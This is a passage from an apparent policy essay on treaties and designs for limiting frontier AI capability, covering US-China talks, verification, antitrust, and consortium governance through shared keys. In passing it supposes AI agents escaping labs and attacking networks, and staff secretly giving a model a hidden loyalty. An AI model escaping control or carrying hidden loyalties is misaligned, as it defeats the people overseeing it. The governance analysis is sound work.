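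The point about ordinary uses is stronger. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that agreements are hardest to reach when inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology runs through the whole economy. Inspectors then have to look almost everywhere, and they see much that has nothing to do with weapons. AI has both features. Nuclear reactors also have civilian uses, but there are only a few hundred of them, and bomb material is physically different from ordinary reactor fuel.

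How long an agreement would take depends on whether the earlier work it builds on is counted. Talks on medium-range missiles began in 1981, the two governments signed in 1987, and inspectors arrived the next year. But those talks relied on satellites in use since the 1960s and followed nearly two decades of negotiation. Governments starting on AI already have better satellites and can track chips that come from very few factories, but they have much less experience of inspecting each other's computers. Ryan treats the difficulty of verification as a reason to begin early, which is sensible even if inspectors never learn to find the smallest training runs.

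The most serious difference is the incentive to cheat. Extra cruiser tonnage could not have given Italy control of the world, but some governments think that a lead in AI might give them that. Goldstein sees China as another obstacle, one that Anthropic's analysis never mentioned. He doubts that Beijing would join a pause and thinks its interest in safeguards is mainly a way to blunt the American lead. In 1946, the Soviet Union similarly suspected that a plan for international control would preserve the American nuclear monopoly. Self-interest doesn't rule out an agreement, since the INF Treaty also served each side's interests, but it makes each government unlikely to accept the other's assurances without evidence.

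### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun with talks and a way to warn each other. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. He also thought Beijing was willing to discuss safeguards because America was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

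Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The proposal left out export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Holding the talks within trade consultations gave them an existing channel, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could disrupt them.

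Later that week, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold further talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term. The difference is harmless in an agreement to talk, but a treaty that limited superintelligence would need both sides to mean the same thing by the word.

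The obvious model is the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The hotline limited no weapons, and the two countries didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until nine years later. But a hotline can help prevent a disaster before any limits are agreed. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack wasn't a deliberate act of war.

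The AI hotline is less clearly defined than its predecessor. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Each government can also decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. The Soviet Union lied about Sverdlovsk for over a decade, and a government whose secret AI project went wrong would have the same reason to lie.

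Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. In July he had called for shared rules and technical standards. Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. China's account of the meeting mentioned no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi's statements are more favourable to international rules than Trump's, but they don't commit China to a limit or to inspections, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing would sign.

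Bessent did report one substantive agreement from Shenzhen, that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI, not how capable it becomes or who has it. It would also be very hard to check, because an observer can't tell from a missile launch whether an officer considered the order or just pressed a button. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

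### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Other governments have tried to start without the two leading powers. In November, France, Canada and several other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

Those absences make the Paris Call a poor basis for any limit, since the two countries most able to build superintelligence have promised nothing. Two leading American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, did sign even though their government didn't, but they can't let in foreign inspectors if it objects.

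UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and methods of verifying their risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

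A year is very short compared with the time earlier treaties took, though it may be enough for a general framework. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements as possible starting points. Guterres can't impose these, and Trump had rejected global regulation four days before the appeal. Independent testing would also require the United States and China to let outsiders examine their companies' best models, which is more access than Washington was willing to give to its biological laboratories in 2001.

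## Whether a capability limit concentrates power or spreads it

A capability limit can spread power or concentrate it, depending on how high it is set, who enforces it and how it ends. The limit would take power away from whichever developer was ahead, but a body that could examine the best models and stop work on them would have power over everyone who builds AI.

### How followers catch up

Suppose the leading developer reaches the ceiling 12 months before its nearest rival. It has to stop there while the rival catches up, so after a year both have equally capable models and neither can overpower the other with a better system. This could make a ceiling appealing even to governments that doubt AI could ever escape human control. Carlsmith thinks such governments could plausibly join a restriction to keep any one nation from making a bid for military supremacy.

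A lower limit on training compute lets more of the developers behind the leader reach it. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 H100s about a month, and at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16, those chips cost about $31 million. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time takes 100,000 chips, which cost about $3.1 billion. Few of the many governments and companies that could afford the smaller cluster could afford the larger one.

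Followers also gain from better methods. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. A developer with a fraction f of the leader's compute would then match a paused leader after

8 × log₂(1/f) months.

That is about 27 months with a tenth of the compute and 53 months with a hundredth. He uses these figures to warn about rogue projects, but they apply equally to followers who obey the rules. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause, unless automated research made up the difference.

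The ceiling removes the leader's advantage in quality, but a country with more chips can still run more copies. The advantage in chips also matters when the ceiling is lifted. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, ten times the compute gives a lead of about eight months. Suppose the ceiling lasts two years, and the leader privately goes on improving its methods threefold a year while its rival only catches up with the methods the leader had at the start. The leader's advantage is then 10 × 9, or ninetyfold, which gives a lead of about 16 months, so a developer that was 12 months ahead when the ceiling took effect could be further ahead after it.

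If the rival had kept up with the new methods, lifting the limit would create a different danger. Several developers would start racing at the same time from the same level of capability, and in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, competitors take the fewest precautions when they are close together.

Regulators could reduce both dangers by raising the capability limit in steps and waiting at each one for followers to catch up. Developers that complied would then never be more than one step apart. But the slowest follower would set the pace, so governments would first have to agree which followers to wait for. Some of those followers would be authoritarian states, and Carlsmith worries about democracies giving up ground to them. Freezing every developer at its current level would avoid giving up that ground, but it would also keep the leader ahead.

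### The enforcer's power

The blogger thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, argues that strict chip controls would necessarily give great power to whoever ran them, because chips are so important and the controls would have to be severe. Leaders could use that power to make their rule permanent, and this danger grows when democracy is already weakening. The result might be worse than extinction if it involved vast suffering. thedavidsj, who advised the US government on chip export controls, thinks severe controls probably create more risk than they prevent.

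An enforcer would know where every large group of chips was and what its owner used it for. If chips needed renewable licences, the enforcer could shut down an opposition party's AI by refusing to renew a licence. Unless somebody inspected the enforcer too, it could run a forbidden project on its own chips and become the only actor above the limit.

Supporters of strict AI controls often cite uranium controls as a precedent. thedavidsj replies that inspectors can monitor a nuclear power station without monitoring the people who use its electricity, whereas controlling AI chips closely means intruding on the people who use them. After months of looking for a technical method that would identify only the dangerous uses and leave the rest private, thedavidsj concluded that there probably isn't one.

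This objection is strongest against low limits, because inspectors must watch far more chip owners. Under the MIRI draft treaty, these would include some university laboratories. A low limit lets more followers catch up but needs a more intrusive enforcer. thedavidsj accepts some milder measures, such as export controls and rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

The danger also grows with time. Suppose a ceiling cuts the risk of losing control of AI from 20% to 5%, but its enforcer has a 1% chance each year of becoming a tyranny that nobody can remove. If the two disasters are equally bad, the ceiling does more good than harm only while

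1 − 0.99ⁿ < 0.15,

where n is the number of years it lasts. That gives it about 16 years. The numbers are invented, and a race without a ceiling could also end in tyranny, which would make a longer restriction worthwhile. But the calculation supports two of the safeguards that Carlsmith suggests, which are dividing oversight among several independent bodies and letting their powers expire unless the members renew them. He also warns that making sure nobody was secretly improving AI methods would take far more frightening surveillance than tracking chips.

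### Why approval draws projects together

If a capability limit is ever to be raised, somebody has to decide when. Within one country, a regulator can do this without owning any AI, but Carlsmith doubts that an equally neutral body could exist between rival countries. Suppose an American company wants permission to build its next model, and its evidence of safety includes its training methods. If some of the officials judging that evidence are Chinese, or may secretly work for China, the United States would expect the methods to leak at once, including to any secret project running on hidden chips.

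Governments could avoid the problem by sharing their methods freely, which would cancel the leader's research advantage and make it easier to merge the projects. Alternatively, one country or alliance could approve its own models and impose the ceiling on everyone else, which would protect its secrets but leave it dominant. If governments accepted neither option, nobody could approve anything, and development would stay stopped until someone broke the agreement.

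One of Carlsmith's central concerns about restraint is the considerable momentum he sees towards a single project or a single dominant actor. Tools that check a model and reveal only the result might let several projects continue separately, if rivals came to trust the tools.

### Rules that favour the companies in front

Part of the cost of safety rules is the same for large and small companies. If compliance cost every frontier developer $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earned $50 billion and 10% at one that earned $500 million. California's law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, but a small company can also build a dangerous model.

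Karpf objects that Amodei wants the law to require tests and audits that Anthropic already performs, so competitors would have to change more than Anthropic would. He believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and expects the company to revise any part that hinders it.

Karpf is also sceptical of embedded evaluators. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have no such backing. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators on much lower pay would eventually apply to work there. If evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would come from people with a stake in the company's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company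 whose accounts it audited before both collapsed.

Some of Anthropic's positions don't fit this account. The company recommends a lower compute threshold, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, though that is the company's own judgement. Amodei's November principles would also make embedded evaluators compulsory. If the government paid the evaluators and could punish companies that obstructed them, much of the objection would no longer apply.

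Unlike a testing rule, a capability ceiling stops the leader from using its main advantage, but it also stops a challenger from winning customers with a better model. Companies would have to compete on price, speed and convenience, and those with hundreds of millions of users would start ahead.

### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Agreeing to delay better models resembles such a deal, even if the purpose is safety, because customers keep paying for older products while every company postpones the cost of new ones. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September essay and asked the US government to mediate discussions between laboratories "or at least enable" them.

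Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They say the companies coordinated largely through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, and that a slowdown would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The subscribers may have trouble proving their case, because executives can publicly endorse the same idea without having made a deal. But the threat of such lawsuits could discourage companies from negotiating a real limit.

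Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build a barrier against competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

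His suspicion is reasonable, since regulation could keep out new competitors while an exemption let existing ones cooperate. Europe's top antitrust official goes further and says competition reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. But competition gives companies little reason to prevent dangers that customers can't see.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One form of guidance is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan they have described. Several experts thought courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the rule of reason, which means judging an agreement by its actual effects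 on competition. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Another expert cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to unsafe engineering, and the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies would face the same difficulty if they defended a slowdown by arguing that competition makes AI unsafe.

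AI laboratories can do a good deal of joint safety work without agreeing to slow down. Miller says in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for this work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Laboratories might, for example, share ways of detecting deceptive models or warn each other about incidents while still deciding separately when to release a product.

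If a slowdown is necessary, the government can order one. A waiting period that Congress imposed on every developer wouldn't require the companies to agree on anything, and voters could replace the legislators who wrote it. A statutory exemption allowing the companies to agree on a slowdown would also need an act of Congress, but the companies would choose how far to slow down. They could adjust the limit faster than Congress as the technology changed. That flexibility is useful, but a regulator with the power to revise the limit could offer it without leaving the decision to the companies.

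### Letting a consortium past the ceiling

The 2023 plan for a Multinational AGI Consortium would let one international project develop AI beyond a limit that applied to everyone else. If the limit had no exceptions, the first developer to exceed it illegally would have no rival at that level. A consortium could stay ahead of secret projects and prepare defences against them. It would also have no lawful competitor pushing it to rush, and its research could show when the limit could safely be raised.

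The main objection to exempting an international project from the limit is that a system's danger doesn't depend only on who builds it. If models just above the limit are safe, every government will ask why it can't build them. If they might escape control, an international project shouldn't build them either, however good its security. A ban without exceptions is also easier to defend, because its supporters don't have to explain why some countries may take a risk forbidden to others.

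This dilemma leaves out uncertainty about where the danger begins. Regulators would probably set the ceiling low to be cautious, so some models above it may be safe, and a project that advanced in small steps might find out which. Suppose the consortium's next step has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, but waiting a year leaves a 3% chance that a secret project will cause one. Taking the step is safer if it prevents the secret project from succeeding, but waiting is safer if the step's risk is instead 10% or if the consortium's discoveries leak and help that project.

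The consortium would also have a reason to keep the ceiling for too long, because it would protect the consortium's monopoly. A separate body should therefore set the ceiling. Under the Baruch Plan, by contrast, one authority would have both owned the dangerous plants and inspected everyone else.

### Votes, vetoes and shared keys

Voting rules restrain a consortium's members only if those who lose a vote can't use the model anyway. Secret sharing, a method from cryptography, can enforce this by encrypting the model and dividing the key into parts. In a simple version for three members, the key is 7 and lies on the line

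y = 7 + 3x.

The members receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key, which is the line's height where x is 0. One member alone can't tell which line is right, because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes every possible key equally likely to anyone with too few points. A system that requires six members uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

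With nine founders, requiring more parts makes abuse harder but also makes justified uses easier to block. The table assumes that each founder has a 10% chance of supporting an abusive use and an 80% chance of supporting a justified one, and that they decide independently.

| Parts required | Founders needed to block a use | Chance that an abusive use goes ahead | Chance that a justified use goes ahead |
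|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 61% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.09% | 98% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.006% | 91% |
| 9 | 1 | One in a billion | 13% |

But allies don't decide independently. The nine founders in Forethought's design are the United States and eight of its allies, and the design requires six parts. If the United States could put enough pressure on five of the others, that requirement wouldn't restrain it, so the design offers less protection than the table suggests. Including China would make collusion less likely but deadlock more likely.

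The votes and keys in Forethought's design also give different countries the final say. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States can block any of them with its 52%. But any six of the nine founders can unlock the model, so the other eight could do it without American consent. The United States also needs its partners' votes to pass a major decision. The founders together hold 67%, barely two-thirds, so if one refused, the United States would need support from non-founding members.

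Shared keys have a more basic weakness. Someone has to create the key without keeping a copy, and the staff who train the model work with it before it is locked. Those staff could copy the model or give it a secret loyalty that no later vote would remove.

### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

Under all these arrangements, company executives or government officials decide how fast AI develops. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a handful of people are making such decisions in private, without political accountability. Many Americans would choose a slower pace. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, and a regulator can't infer from a general wish to slow down where to set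 a ceiling or whom to trust to enforce it.

One proposal is to let a citizens' assembly set the pace of AI development. Members of such an assembly, usually chosen by lot, study evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang argue that the race between laboratories depends on the race between countries, because American companies and officials cite China as the main reason to resist binding rules. They regard both races as stag hunts, in which assurance that the others are holding back matters more than a world authority to force restraint.

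Embedded evaluators could provide part of that assurance. But the laboratories bring them in and choose the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust their conclusions. Landemore and Tang want a witness that all sides find credible. They propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and national governments.

Landemore's earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes a three-stage process. First, AI systems would consult hundreds of millions of people about what AI should do and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then discuss and revise the draft together online. Finally, national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would feed their results into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft. The online stage has some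 precedent in Meta's 2022 discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment on its virtual-reality platform.

Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and that AI models could distort people's views, since some models are more secular or individualist than any society. The final text would carry about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments can violate without any court stopping them. She hopes governments would follow it to avoid damaging their reputations or being excluded from joint safety research or favourable chip supplies.

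Those penalties are unlikely to stop a government that expects a decisive strategic advantage. The first stage would also depend on products from the companies whose power the assembly was meant to check. Members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to criticise their own governments' AI programmes.

A citizens' assembly is better suited to deciding how much risk people should accept than to judging whether a particular model exceeds it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there may be little time to deliberate, and review afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. For a capability ceiling, an assembly could choose the acceptable level of risk and leave the measurements to inspectors. A government or treaty body would still need to enforce the assembly's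 decision.

### Designs that serve both aims

A ceiling that applies to everyone and rises in steps can limit capability and prevent a monopoly. Trailing developers need time to catch up before each step, and separate bodies should set the ceiling, inspect and punish breaches. This design delays stronger models and their benefits. The United States would also have to give up its lead over China, and both countries would have to accept inspectors.

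Licensing by a national regulator that owns no AI can both limit what systems can do and keep capability out of any single actor's hands within one country, as long as the rules don't drive out smaller competitors. It needs no foreign consent, but it can't restrain anyone abroad, so it can slow development only as far as the country's lead over other countries allows. It also doesn't stop the government from becoming the single actor that holds the capability, unless courts and legislators can control how it uses AI.

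Exempting a consortium from a capability limit treats countries unequally, because its members could exceed a limit that most countries would have to obey. It also leaves some risk of losing control, since shared keys restrain the people who use a model but can't contain a model that has escaped. The exemption can guard against both loss of control and concentrated power only if a careful project can control what it builds and the consortium's members are independent enough to refuse one another.

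A private agreement between leading laboratories fails to keep control of AI capability from being concentrated, because it leaves a few executives to decide how long everyone waits for more capable systems. A limit that one superpower imposed on the rest of the world would fail too, because nobody could make the superpower obey it.
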